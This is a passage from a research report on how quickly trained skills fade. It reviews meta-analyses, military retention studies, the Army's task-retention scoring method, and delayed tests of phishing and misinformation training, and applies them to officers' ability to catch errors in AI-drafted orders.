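|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.49 | 6.5 months |
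| Speed | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.89 | 13 months |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.06 | 2.47 | 11 months |

The half-loss time is the point at which the line reaches half of the gain:

half-loss time = (gain / 2 − loss at month zero) / loss per month

For accuracy, this is (0.745 − 0.25) / 0.08, or about 6.2 months, which differs a little from the published figure because of rounding.

The half-loss time depends on how much people learned as well as on how fast they forget. If accuracy falls as the line predicts, graduates of a course that improved performance by 0.8 standard deviations lose half of that gain in about two months, while graduates of a course that improved it by 2.5 take about a year. This is a large part of the reason the half-loss time for mixed measures is so long, since most of those measures come from medical and dental tasks, where trainees start with very little skill and gain a great deal.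 The figures also don't establish that accuracy fades faster than speed, because the difference between 0.08 and 0.06 a month is not statistically significant.

The straight line is also only an approximation. It shows a loss of 0.25 in accuracy when no time has passed, which suggests that people lose some of the skill quickly and the rest more slowly. Curves fitted the accuracy data better, but Tatel kept the line because the curves implied that performance would eventually rise again without practice. Taken literally, the line implies that people lose all their gains in accuracy after about 15 months and then become worse than they were before training. The choice between a line and a curve therefore affects any refresher interval calculated from it.

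Few of the studies waited as long as six months. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than half a year. (Tatel left two studies with gaps of five and ten years out of the line, because they would have distorted it.)

Even for motor skills, the average is a poor guide to how much any particular skill will fade. The length of the gap in practice explained only about 14% of the variation between studies of accuracy. At six months, the fitted line predicts a loss of 0.72 standard deviations, but the remaining variation is so large that the true change for a given task and group could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.0 to a gain of about 0.5.

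### What makes the loss faster or slower

Tatel looked for features that would explain this variation. The clearest was whether the task came from a laboratory or from real life. Accuracy fell by 0.16 a month on laboratory tasks and by only about 0.05 on real-world ones. For military and transport tasks, the estimated monthly loss is zero. That estimate rests on 66 effects, and those tasks still show a loss at month zero, so it doesn't show that soldiers never forget. Still, it suggests that a headline rate of 0.08 is too high for many real jobs.

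People also retained complex skills somewhat better than simple ones. This effect is hard to separate from that of real-world tasks, which were also more complex. People retained open-loop tasks better than closed-loop ones on mixed measures, but the two did not differ on accuracy.

When people had a few chances to perform the task during the gap, or had already taken one delayed test, their monthly loss of accuracy was smaller by 0.06, which is most of the average loss. Tatel deliberately included studies in which people used the skill infrequently, so the analysis doesn't estimate skill loss without any practice. People in those studies were practising the same skill they were later tested on, unlike officers who use an AI tool without checking its output.

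People told to be accurate, and scored on accuracy, also showed less loss than people whose instructions stressed speed, or both speed and accuracy. Tatel doubts that the instructions affected memory. More likely, they changed how people balanced speed against accuracy on the day of the test.

### Why the studies may hide some of the loss

That balance between speed and accuracy is a general problem for research on retention. Someone who returns to a task after months away may slow down to avoid mistakes, so a researcher who records only accuracy sees no loss. Sauer and colleagues saw something like this in the spacecraft simulator, where people took longer to diagnose faults after eight months but kept the cabin out of danger. A delayed test without time pressure could make an officer's checking look as good as ever, even if the officer now needs twice as long and won't have that time in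 an exercise.

Relearning also hides loss, as in Adams's sixty-item test. In the early twentieth century, psychologists taught themselves to type or trained people to juggle, then tested the skill again after years without practice. The first attempts were usually well below the old standard, but relearning took much less time than the original learning. Tatel used only the first trial of each delayed test where possible, but many authors had published only an average over the whole test.

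In 378 of the 1,352 effects in Tatel's dissertation, people did better at the delayed test than at the end of training. Most of those tests took place within a week, when the test may have served as another practice session, but 122 took place later. Tatel thinks that relearning, trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and unreported practice have probably all made the estimates of loss too small.

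Ackerman and Tatel (2024), in *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, had 150 people learn four tasks and come back after a month. Two tasks were simulations of air traffic control, and two were versions of a search task that draws on perception and memory. Different ways of measuring and analysing the results led to biased conclusions about how much people had forgotten, especially where relearning was involved. Ackerman and Tatel concluded that, despite all the research, there is still no definitive answer on how much skill people keep after a period of disuse.

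Another experiment suggests how large the effect of relearning can be. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) trained 27 teams of three students for five hours on a simulated rescue from a burning oil rig. The students returned after 73 days on average. Some played a mission of up to ten minutes alone, handling every role, before playing one as a team, while others started with the team mission. Team performance decayed by about 0.71 standard deviations more in the teams that skipped the solo mission, which is about as much as Tatel's line predicts people will lose in six months.

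This also casts doubt on the finding that complex skills last longer. As Arthur, Naber and colleagues point out, a test that covers all the parts of a complex task takes longer, which gives people more time to relearn the task.

Publication bias could distort the estimates in either direction. Researchers who evaluate a course may find it easier to publish good retention than bad. Theses, technical reports and other unpublished work showed a larger average loss of accuracy than journal articles and book chapters (0.53 against 0.35), although the difference was not clearly significant. But the loss grew 0.09 a month more slowly in the unpublished work, a difference as large as the average monthly loss. Some of the largest losses also came from very small studies, as one would expect if small studies get published only when their results are dramatic. All this makes the 6.5-month figure less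 certain, but gives no reason to raise or lower it.

### Do the averages apply to judging AI advice?

The 6.5-month figure mostly describes skills of a different kind from override decisions, so it is not an estimate for them. Tatel counted a task only if people had to demonstrate the skill with a physical action other than speech, and excluded tests that asked them to describe a procedure or recognise the right answer. An officer who strikes a false control measure from an order performs a physical action, but the skill is in knowing that the measure is false. Tatel also left out letter detection and visual search, which earlier meta-analyses had included. Those tasks are closer than golf or intubation to finding an invented name on a page. The separation is not complete, because the motor tasks include diagnosing faults in a tank turret.

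The two older analyses did include mental tasks, and their results suggest that override discrimination would fade faster than a typical motor skill. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks and on measures of accuracy, and the largest losses in Wang's collection were on tasks with moderate mental and minimal physical demands. The first-week losses, 1.01 for all skills and 0.13 for motor skills, also fit this pattern.

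This inference is weak, though, because Arthur and colleagues compared studies that also differed in their participants, training and tests, rather than assigning the same people to cognitive and physical tasks. The confusion over open-loop tasks shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The gap between 1.15 and 0.75 is also an average over all lengths of time without practice, so it can't be converted into a rate per month.

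"Cognitive" also covers a wide range of tasks, from memorising syllables, which people forget in days, to running a complicated operation. Arthur, Naber and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a command-and-control simulation in which individuals lost only 0.11 standard deviations in eight weeks, and teams 0.12. Checking a staff's order with an AI tool looks more like that simulation than like memorising syllables. If complex, real-world skills really are durable, that would offset some or all of the disadvantage of cognitive skills.

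Different errors may depend on different kinds of memory. Noticing a control measure that looks wrong is partly recognition, and people do relatively well on recognition tests after a delay. Noticing that the risk assessment is missing requires the officer to recall, without a prompt, that there should be one. Based on the 1998 results, officers would probably lose the ability to spot omissions sooner. They would probably also do worse after moving to a new staff or a redesigned tool, because conditions would no longer resemble those of the course. Both predictions are guesses that these analyses don't confirm.

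The averages are least informative about the habit of checking advice and the readiness to override it. A standardized loss of accuracy doesn't separate d′ from c, so a meta-analysis would combine Adams's problem with Baker's. A surgeon who goes months without doing a procedure gets no practice at it, but an officer may spend the same months accepting advice that is nearly always right, which could raise c without any forgetting.

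On this evidence, a unit should expect that knowledge of how an aid fails will fade in somewhat less than 6.5 months, but an average over hundreds of unrelated tasks gives no good basis for saying how much less. The US Army has tried a more specific approach, which rates a task's features to predict how fast soldiers will forget it.

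## Military field studies and the Army's method for predicting forgetting

The Army developed its method from retests of soldiers who had gone months without practising their tasks. Field studies like these follow people with real jobs over the gaps commanders have to plan for, and some of the tasks mix procedure with judgment. But researchers can't control what soldiers do between tests or who comes back for the second one. None of these studies tested how well soldiers judge a machine's advice.

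### Job knowledge and weapons skill after leaving active duty

In January 1991, the US Army called up former soldiers for Operation Desert Storm, the campaign to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. They belonged to the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of people who have left their units, usually get no further training, and must return if the Army needs them. Four Army researchers, Wisher, Sabol, Sukenik and Kern, gathered test scores for 6,390 of them and estimated how long each had been away. Evans (1992) summarises their findings in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*. Job knowledge, measured by written tests, faded mostly within six months, while skill with weapons, measured by hands-on qualification tests, faded mostly after ten months.

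An officer's knowledge of how an AI tool fails is more like the job knowledge in the written tests than like shooting, so this result supports the expectation that this knowledge would fade sooner than a motor skill. However, the ten-month figure is less solid than it sounds, because the Army recalled only people who had entered the pool within the previous year, so "after ten months" covers only about two months. The soldiers who had been away for three months were also not the same people as those away for eleven.

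Time away explained little of the difference between soldiers. *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills* (Goodwin, 2006), a review for the Army Research Institute, reports that the four researchers combined time away with aptitude, pay grade and earlier scores on a job qualification test. Together these explained an average of about 20% of the variation in written scores and only about 2% in hands-on scores. Soldiers' ratings of their own skill predicted their performance well. That may not hold for judging AI advice, where mistakes are harder to see than a missed target.

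Evans studied one company of 241 recalled infantrymen more closely and found little apparent loss of basic skills. Their length of time in the reserve was generally unrelated to their performance. But the tests covered physical fitness, machine-gun firing and rifle shooting, and the scores came from refresher training, where relearning could have hidden some loss.

Two years later, the Army tested volunteers who had been away for much longer. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, gave combat engineers a written test before and after five days of refresher training. The engineers had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. On the first test, those away for over four years did not score systematically worse than those away for two years or less. Goodwin thinks the most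 likely explanation is that most of the forgetting had happened within two years, and that the study was too small to detect any further decline. If so, a refresher has to come early to prevent much of the loss.

After the same five days of training, 93% of engineers in the upper half of the Army's aptitude scale reached the 70% pass mark on the second written test, compared with 47% of those in the lower half. Wisher and colleagues warn that one correct performance during a refresher does not prove the skill has returned, because the soldier may be copying what the instructor did a few minutes earlier. They argue that understanding a job helps people remember its procedures, citing earlier research in which soldiers who understood how a communications network worked were better at remembering how to operate it. Sauer and colleagues suggested much the same about their spacecraft simulator.

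Other military evidence suggests that knowledge can last much longer than six months. Goodwin cites a study of Israeli missile operators whose knowledge of procedures didn't decline until after twelve months. He also cites a 1999 Army review in which job knowledge and decision skills generally fell by less than 20% over two years. Decision skills are the closest of these to override discrimination, which is encouraging. The conflict with the Desert Storm findings may come from differences in the tests or in how well people had learned the material.

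### Procedures that fade within weeks

Goodwin notes that pilots can keep their skill at manoeuvring an aircraft for months or years, but their memory for procedures such as starting and shutting down the engine can decline to unsafe levels within weeks.

The Army has had similar worries about the software that its staffs use to send orders, maps and reports. Leaders often told researchers that soldiers quickly forget how to use it, but Goodwin found very little data on this. In one study of an intelligence system, 21 people tested two months after training averaged 90%, and two people tested after a year averaged 78%, but two people are far too few to establish a rate of decay.

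The best evidence was an experiment Sanders published in 1999, using a digital system for armoured vehicles. After 30 days without practice, proficiency had dropped by 52% for making and sending map overlays and by 23% for sending text reports. The same people had learned both tasks on the same system, so the difference must come from the tasks or how Sanders taught and tested them. Some of the trouble with overlays came from the software, because clicking the "send" button did not send them.

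Knowing which button to press is a small part of using such a system well, so Goodwin distinguishes between operating a system and employing it, which includes managing the information it delivers. In experiments by Folds, Blunt and Stanley, cadets and students searched a stream of unfiltered reports for signs of incidents such as sniper fire or terrorist activity. Some of the incidents only looked like terrorism. The first version of a course on biases made participants better at identifying these traps, but they reported as many false incidents as before. After taking a revised version, participants avoided almost all of the false incidents. Goodwin describes no later retest, so it isn't clear how long the benefit lasted.

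Combat lifesaving, or first aid for battlefield injuries, combines procedure and judgment. Soldiers work through a memorised list in order of urgency, starting with catastrophic bleeding and the airway, and judge how serious each sign is. A staff officer checking a machine-drafted order likewise needs a list of what the order should contain and the judgment to assess its contents.

In *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months*, Landman, de Vries and Binsch (2022) tested 40 Dutch soldiers at the end of a three- or four-week course, then again two and six months later. In each test, the soldiers treated a medical mannequin in two 20-minute scenarios while an instructor scored their actions. Medical experts had classified some actions as critical, meaning that an error put the patient at direct risk of dying.

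| | End of course | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical actions performed correctly | 83.6% | 79.4% | 72.0% |
| Other actions performed correctly | 71.8% | 62.2% | 58.7% |

The average number of critical errors per scenario rose from 3.4 at the end of the course to 5.8 six months later. The soldiers' scores were close together at the end of the course, with a standard deviation of 8.0, so the fall of 11.6 percentage points in critical actions is a standardized loss of about 1.45, or about 1.0 using the wider spread of scores at six months. Tatel's line for the accuracy of motor skills predicts a loss of only 0.72 after the same time.

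The half-loss time is unknown because the soldiers took no test before the course. They lost about 14% of what they had gained if untrained soldiers would have scored zero on critical actions, or about 35% if untrained soldiers would have scored 50% using common sense alone.

The comparison between the end of the course and six months is more reliable than the two-month result, because a different instructor scored the test at two months. The loss without practice may be larger than the table shows, because the soldiers had read or practised the material a median of twice during the six months and the two-month test gave them another rehearsal.

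About half the soldiers had taken a more individualized version of the course, in which they planned part of their own study. At the end of the course, they performed 77.8% of the non-critical actions correctly, compared with 67.3% for soldiers from the classroom version. Two months later, the scores were 61.6% and 62.6%, respectively. Choosing between the courses based on the final test would have meant choosing an advantage that disappeared within two months.

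Landman and colleagues recommend an extra refresher within two months of the course. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment didn't compare refreshers given at different times. The soldiers made several critical errors per scenario on the day they finished the course, so an early refresher would also have to teach some of them things they had never mastered.

### Pilots who kept flying

The reservists had left active duty, but officers who take a course on AI tools usually go straight back to work. The F-16 study by Holt and colleagues is closer to their situation because it measured residual decay in pilots who continued their normal duties.

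Twenty-seven teams of four pilots signed up. Each team spent five days at an Air Force laboratory in Arizona, fighting simulated battles in networked cockpits, with tests at the start and end of the week. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to return after three months or six, and required all four pilots to come back. Seven teams couldn't return, and software faults made the data from two others unusable. Of the remaining 18 teams (72 pilots), 11 returned after three months and seven after six.

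Performance did not decline significantly on any measure of how the battles turned out, including the number of enemy attackers stopped, how close the attackers got, the pilots' own losses and the share of their missiles that scored a kill. Five process measures recorded how well pilots kept enemy aircraft out of dangerous range. Surprisingly, the three-month group got worse on all five (by 7% to 42%), while the six-month group got better (by 23% to 59%).

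Pilots are unlikely to forget for three months and then improve. Holt and colleagues suggest that the three-month group may have returned after a quiet spell and the six-month group during a period of active training. They asked pilots to record what they did in between on a weekly online form, but no pilot completed every form. All five results concern how close enemy aircraft came, so they probably reflect one odd difference between the groups rather than five separate ones.

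Holt and colleagues suspect that skill did decay and that their study failed to detect it. With only 18 teams, the statistical tests could easily miss a real decline, and most measures did get slightly worse. The pilots were also very experienced, averaging 930 hours in the F-16. Some had attended this kind of training before, and some may have prepared for the return visit. Most importantly, all had continued to fly and train.

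The test was also too easy to detect some kinds of loss. By the end of the first week, pilots were winning almost every battle, so a pilot who had become better than the test could measure might lose a good deal of skill before the score fell. A course on AI advice could easily have the same problem. If every graduate finds all the planted errors in the final exercise, a similar exercise six months later won't show a decline until it is fairly serious. The errors need to vary in difficulty, and some should be hard enough for good graduates to miss.

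At most, the study suggests that such skills don't decline sharply in experienced people who keep practising. It gives no evidence that the skills survive six months without practice.

### Ten questions about a task

Field studies are slow and expensive, and the Army has too many tasks to test each one, so in the early 1980s the Army Research Institute paid for a method to predict forgetting from a description of the task. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) calls the computer version the User's Decision Aid, and later writers use that name for the whole method. Someone who knows the task well answers up to ten questions about it, looks up the points for each answer and adds them up. A low total means that soldiers will forget the task quickly.

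| Question | Points for each answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Do soldiers use a job aid or memory aid? | Yes 1, no 0 |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 |
| 3. How many steps does the task have? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more than ten 0 |
| 4. Must the steps follow a set order? | None 10, all 5, some 0 |
| 5. Can soldiers tell from the task itself whether they are doing it correctly? | All steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 |
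| 6. Is there a time limit? | None 40, easy to meet 35, hard to meet 0 |
| 7. How much thinking does the task require? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 |
| 8. How many facts must soldiers memorise? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more than eight 0 |
| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | No facts to remember 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 |
| 10. How much motor skill does the task require? | None 2, a little 0, a considerable amount 16, a great deal 3 |

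Some answers let the user skip other questions. If there is no aid, the user skips the question about its quality. An excellent aid guides soldiers through the whole task, so the user skips questions 3 to 5. If the task has only one step, the user skips questions 4 and 5.

The user then looks up the total in a table, which gives the expected share of soldiers in a unit who can still do the task after a given number of weeks or months. In the manual's example, a task scores 140, and the table predicts that 36% of soldiers will be able to do it 16 weeks after they last practised.

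### Scoring a decision to override

Suppose an officer has to decide whether a travel time in a machine-drafted order is wrong. The officer needs to check the distance, the condition of the road and the speed of the vehicles, so the task has two to five steps, which can be done in any order. A wrong travel time looks as tidy as a right one, so the task has no built-in check. The thinking is complex, and the officer has to remember four to eight rules of thumb that are somewhat hard to recall. The task requires no motor skill.

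The total then depends mainly on the time limit and on whether the officer has a job aid, such as a checklist with the relevant rules.

| Question | No aid, hard time limit | No aid, easy time limit | Very good aid, easy time limit | Excellent aid, easy time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aid | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Quality of aid | skip | skip | 25 | 56 |
| 3. Steps | 14 | 14 | 14 | skip |
| 4. Order | 10 | 10 | 10 | skip |
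| 5. Built-in check | 0 | 0 | 0 | skip |
| 6. Time limit | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 7. Thinking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8. Number of facts | 13 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 9. Difficulty of facts | 12 | 12 | 12 | 34 |
| 10. Motor skill | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **54** | **89** | **120** | **151** |

*Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training* (Stothard and Nicholson, 2001), a report for the Australian Army, quotes the prediction that 45% of soldiers would still do a task with a score of 120 correctly two weeks after the last practice. By this method, fewer than half of the officers with a very good checklist could judge the travel time after two weeks, and even fewer of those without one. Only the excellent aid raises the decision's score above the 140 points of the manual's example.

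An excellent aid would have to let an officer get the right answer with no other information or help. A checklist could probably do that for spotting a missing risk assessment. It is harder to imagine one that could do it for checking a travel time, let alone for judging whether a course of action is sound. Rose and colleagues caution that job aids generally help less with higher-level thinking than with memorised facts and set procedures. Still, a decent checklist adds 31 points to the score in this example and is much cheaper than a course.

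### How good the predictions are

The evidence behind the method isn't strong enough to justify retraining officers every week or two, the schedule these numbers imply if taken literally.

In the main test of the method, Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985, *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*) trained about 140 artillery soldiers in 22 tasks and retested them at two-month intervals. The method's predictions correlated with the actual results at about 0.90, while Goodwin reports correlations of around 0.30 for predictions from the soldiers' aptitude scores. He also reports that experts who rate the same task with the ten questions give very similar answers.

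But a high correlation shows only that the method ranks tasks well. If it predicted that 70%, 50% and 30% of soldiers would remember three tasks, and the true figures were 90%, 70% and 50%, the correlation would be perfect but every prediction would be 20 points too low. The method's actual errors seem to have been of this kind. According to Stothard and Nicholson, soldiers remembered more than it predicted, and the gap widened over time. They also say that only one study had compared the predictions with soldiers' actual performance.

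Sanders's experiment with the digital system, which they don't discuss, found that the method overestimated retention instead. It predicted that people would retain 67% of their skill with overlays after 30 days, but they retained 48%. For text reports, it predicted 92% and they retained 77%. Only the difference for text reports was statistically significant. Since the method has underestimated retention for artillery tasks and overestimated it for software, no simple correction would make it suitable for AI advice.

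The method also assumes that everyone can do the task when training ends, and it ignores how thoroughly they learned it. Stothard and Nicholson consider this a serious flaw. The artillery study partly supports the method, because half of its soldiers kept practising until they had done each task correctly two more times, and this made little lasting difference. At the first retest, they had a higher pass rate than the other soldiers on only four of the 22 tasks. But Goodwin notes that two extra repetitions may have been too few to matter.

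The US Navy later adapted the questions. Sayala, Carey and Stoloff (2010), in *Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training*, asked panels of experts to answer them for skills in three naval trades, and to judge separately how likely sailors were to lose each skill. The experts usually thought sailors would be very likely to lose the low-scoring skills after six months without use (a correlation of −0.70). This is weak support for the method, because the same experts provided both sets of answers and nobody tested any sailors. It shows mainly that the questions match what experienced trainers already believe. Sayala and colleagues list performance tests as a next step.

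Even so, an approximate ranking could be useful. Goodwin suggests using the method to find the most perishable digital skills, then testing a selection of them. The same approach could work for the checks an officer makes on a machine-drafted order. For example, comparing a unit designation with the division's order takes a few steps in a fixed sequence (5 points instead of 10), and most of the steps have a built-in check because a mismatch is visible (19). The thinking is simple (28), and the officer needs only one to three easy facts (18 and 31). With an easy time limit and no job aid, the total is 152, compared with 89 for judging the travel time. A short refresher should therefore spend more time on travel times than on unit designations.

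None of the ten questions covers whether soldiers will realise that the task needs doing. In an Army test, an instructor tells them which task to perform, but nobody tells a staff officer to check the third unit designation on page nine. The method would give this check a reassuring score even if the officer had lost the habit of making it.

The time limit can mislead for a similar reason. Rose and colleagues tell users to rate a task as the Army tests it, not as soldiers perform it on operations. Judging the travel time scores 89 if the final test of a course has an easy time limit, but 54 if the limit is hard to meet, which is closer to the conditions of an exercise. A unit would therefore need to test its officers under realistic time pressure for the prediction to apply well to real work.

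### Pass-or-fail scores and graded judgment

The method predicts how many soldiers will pass a test, and the Army usually tests a task as a set procedure. In the studies behind the method, a soldier passed by completing the task without an error. This standard makes sense for preparing a weapon, where one missed step can be fatal, but it gives a very different picture of forgetting than counting correct steps does. If a task has ten steps and each soldier has a 95% chance of remembering each one, soldiers will get 95% of the steps right on average, but only about 60% of them will pass. In an early trial with vehicle mechanics, where one error was enough to fail, Rose and colleagues found little or no loss in the number of steps performed correctly after two months, with an average of less than one error per task.

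Flawless performance is too strict a standard for judging advice. The freshly trained officers in the earlier example override 80% of wrong advice. Given an order with ten errors, only about 11% of them would catch all ten, so most would fail on the last day of the course. A commander would have to set a lower pass mark, and the same loss of skill would look larger or smaller depending on that mark. Adams and Baker both override 60% of wrong advice after six months. If officers need to catch at least seven errors out of ten, the expected pass rate for officers like them falls from 88% at the end of training to 38% six months later. If they need only five, it falls from 99% to 83%.

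Neither pass mark would distinguish Adams's loss of sensitivity from Baker's reluctance to override. Limiting how much correct advice an officer may reject would help a little, but it would add a second arbitrary threshold. A score of 89 from the Army's ten questions also can't be converted into a d′ or a criterion.

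## Delayed tests of other judgment training

Some studies of civilians can be used to calculate d′, which the Army's questions can't. In several fields, researchers have taught people to tell good emails, news posts or health claims from bad ones and tested them again weeks or months later. The results carry over only in part because these people weren't judging advice from a decision aid, but they are the closest substitute for a delayed test of override discrimination.

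### Phishing emails at the office

A phishing email imitates a genuine message to get the reader to open a harmful link or attachment. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) studied a training programme at a German state surveying office with about 2,200 employees. Everyone had to attend a tutorial of three to four hours, which also covered passwords and general security. In the part on phishing, instructors showed a series of emails. For each one, they asked the audience whether it was genuine, had someone justify the answer, and then explained the correct answer. Employees learned, for example, to check where a link really leads and to spot addresses that use "rn" to imitate "m".

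In the test, volunteers sorted twenty screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. Each test in the table had a different group of employees, so nobody's score benefited from an earlier test. The last column shows how much of the original gain in d′ remained.

| Time of test | People | d′ | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | |
| Just after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
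| Four months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| Six months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| Eight months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |

Half of the gain was gone after about four months. This is the closest figure so far to a half-loss time for override discrimination, and it is shorter than the 6.5 months for accuracy in motor skills, as expected from the older meta-analyses. But it is very imprecise, because with groups this small, the share of the gain left at four months could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

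Reinheimer and colleagues recommend a reminder after six months, because by then scores were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. But statistical significance depends on sample size as much as on memory. Scores fell only slightly between four months, when the improvement was still significant, and six months. With larger groups, the six-month improvement might well have been significant too. An organisation that waits until the improvement is no longer significant has already gone months with less than half of the original benefit.

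The criterion stayed within about 0.15 of zero at every test and did not change significantly. On average, then, these employees became more like Adams, who can no longer recognise an error, than like Baker, who has only become reluctant to act on one. If the same holds for AI advice, a refresher would need to include practice at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The task resembles checking a machine-drafted order, since both involve something that looks convincing but has an error that a particular check would reveal. But the employees knew they were looking for phishing, and the screenshots already showed the address behind each link, so the test measured whether they could interpret the evidence, not whether they would have looked for it. The researchers also excluded 26 people who admitted to looking things up, which is reasonable in a test of knowledge, although looking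 things up is much of the skill that staff need at work.

At six months, other employees saw one of four reminders and took the test straight afterwards. Average d′ was 1.56 after a short text, 1.61 after a longer one, and between 1.7 and 1.8 after either a video or a pair of interactive example emails. The researchers compared these scores with those from before the tutorial, but the benefit looks much smaller against the 1.45 of colleagues who took the six-month test without a reminder, which is a fairer comparison. After the interactive examples, people were also more inclined to call an email phishing (c was −0.43, compared with 0.12 before the tutorial). This may be because both examples were phishing emails. A refresher on AI errors that never shows a correct output could similarly make people more inclined to judge outputs wrong.

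Six months after the reminders, the video group averaged 1.77 and the interactive group 1.96, compared with about 1.43 for people who had taken the earlier test without a reminder. But these averages cover only the 12 to 20 people in each group whose answers the researchers could link across both tests. When unlinked participants are included, the advantage is only about 0.1. The reminders probably helped, but we can't tell from this experiment which kind works best or how long the benefit lasts.

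### Phishing in people's own inboxes

Training looks less effective in trials that send simulated attacks to employees' real inboxes. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received a fake phishing email about once a month. Clicking its link led to a training page, or to an error message for the control group. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

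More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later, though people who finish training may be more careful anyway.

All employees also had to take a security course once a year, on dates that varied from person to person, so Ho and colleagues could look for signs of forgetting. They found none. People who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year before. The course probably hardly changed what people did with their email, so there was little improvement to fade, though the result could also mean that the skill never fades. A unit that tracked only its officers' performance after training could likewise mistake a useless course for one that taught a durable skill.

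Click rates also can't separate sensitivity from criterion, because they don't count the genuine emails that people wrongly ignore. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) addresses part of this problem by distinguishing what phishing training teaches from its effects as a reminder and a deterrent. Ho and colleagues report that trained employees in that experiment did no better than employees who only received emails about the consequences of failing future tests. The reminder seems to account for most of the training's effect on clicking.

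*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a better result from a year of continuous training and simulated attacks at 20 companies. Among more than 1,300 employees, the attacks' success rate nearly halved within six months and then levelled off. Some of that fall could reflect differences between the emails, given how widely click rates varied in San Diego. Because the training never stopped, the result is evidence about what regular practice can maintain, not about how fast the skill fades without it.

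The German volunteers were trying to spot phishing. An officer under a deadline is more like the San Diego employees, who were trying to get through their email. So a four-month half-loss time may measure how long people can judge advice when asked to, and be a poor guide to how long they keep doing it unprompted.

### Misinformation, and the effect of taking a test

Psychologists have run larger delayed tests of inoculation, which warns people about misinformation and shows them weakened examples of how it works. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) report five experiments with 11,759 Americans in total. The table shows three of them, with effects given as standardized mean differences from an untrained control group.

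| Training | What the test measured | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | Dropout by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a misleading climate petition | Belief that climate scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 48% |
| Game about six misinformation techniques | Distrust of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | 47% |
| 30-second video about emotional language | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 60% |

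Only the video experiment measured discrimination. The game experiment scored people on how unreliable they found misleading posts, so a player who learned to distrust everything would have scored very well. The climate experiment tested belief in a single fact. In the video experiment, Maertens and colleagues made a manipulative and a neutral version of each news story and showed each participant one of them at random. The score was the difference between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. A participant who became equally suspicious of both would not score higher, so this score is closer to d′ (discrimination) than to c (response bias).

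The video was the shortest training and had the smallest effect, but nearly 80% of that effect remained after a month. This is probably because everyone in that experiment had also taken the test on the first day, which gave them a chance to practise. In an earlier video experiment by the same team, in which each person took only one test, the effect was no longer significant after about two weeks.

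*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,176 participants in total. In the first, people who took a test right after watching a video were still better than a control group two days later at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, by 0.42 standard deviations. For people who took their first test after two days, the difference was 0.01. The second experiment used a game and gave very similar results.

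The pattern is similar over longer periods. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) describes three experiments with the same game, in which the control group played Tetris. When 151 participants rated headlines at regular intervals, the game's effect remained stable for at least three months. In the next experiment, 194 participants took no regular tests, and the effect was no longer significant after two months.

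If judging AI advice works the same way, a course should end with a test in which officers apply what they have just learned, even if nobody needs the scores. The result also gives researchers another reason to test different people at each interval, as in the German study.

Between 47% and 60% of participants had dropped out by the last test, so the results call for some caution. Dropout was similar in every group, which makes it less likely to have caused the effects. People who return for a survey about misinformation after a month may also remember more than people who don't.

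### What a booster needs to contain

A booster session is a short refresher given before the first training has worn off. In the video experiment, Maertens and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a second video about nine days after the first. One booster repeated the original video, which contained a warning and an explanation of how manipulation works. Another had only the warning, with emotional music. A memory booster explained the techniques again without the warning.

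| Second video | Effect on telling posts apart after 29 days |
|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 |
| Warning only | 0.26 |
| Original repeated | 0.25 |
| Explanation only | 0.44 |

A warning on its own added almost nothing. It did not even make people more motivated to resist misinformation, which was its purpose. This result is compatible with that of the phishing trial with the deterrent emails, because the two studies measured different things. People can avoid a phishing link by becoming more suspicious of every link, but to score well on the pairs of posts, they had to know what distinguishes a manipulative post from a neutral one. In the earlier example, a warning may be enough for Baker but won't help Adams much.

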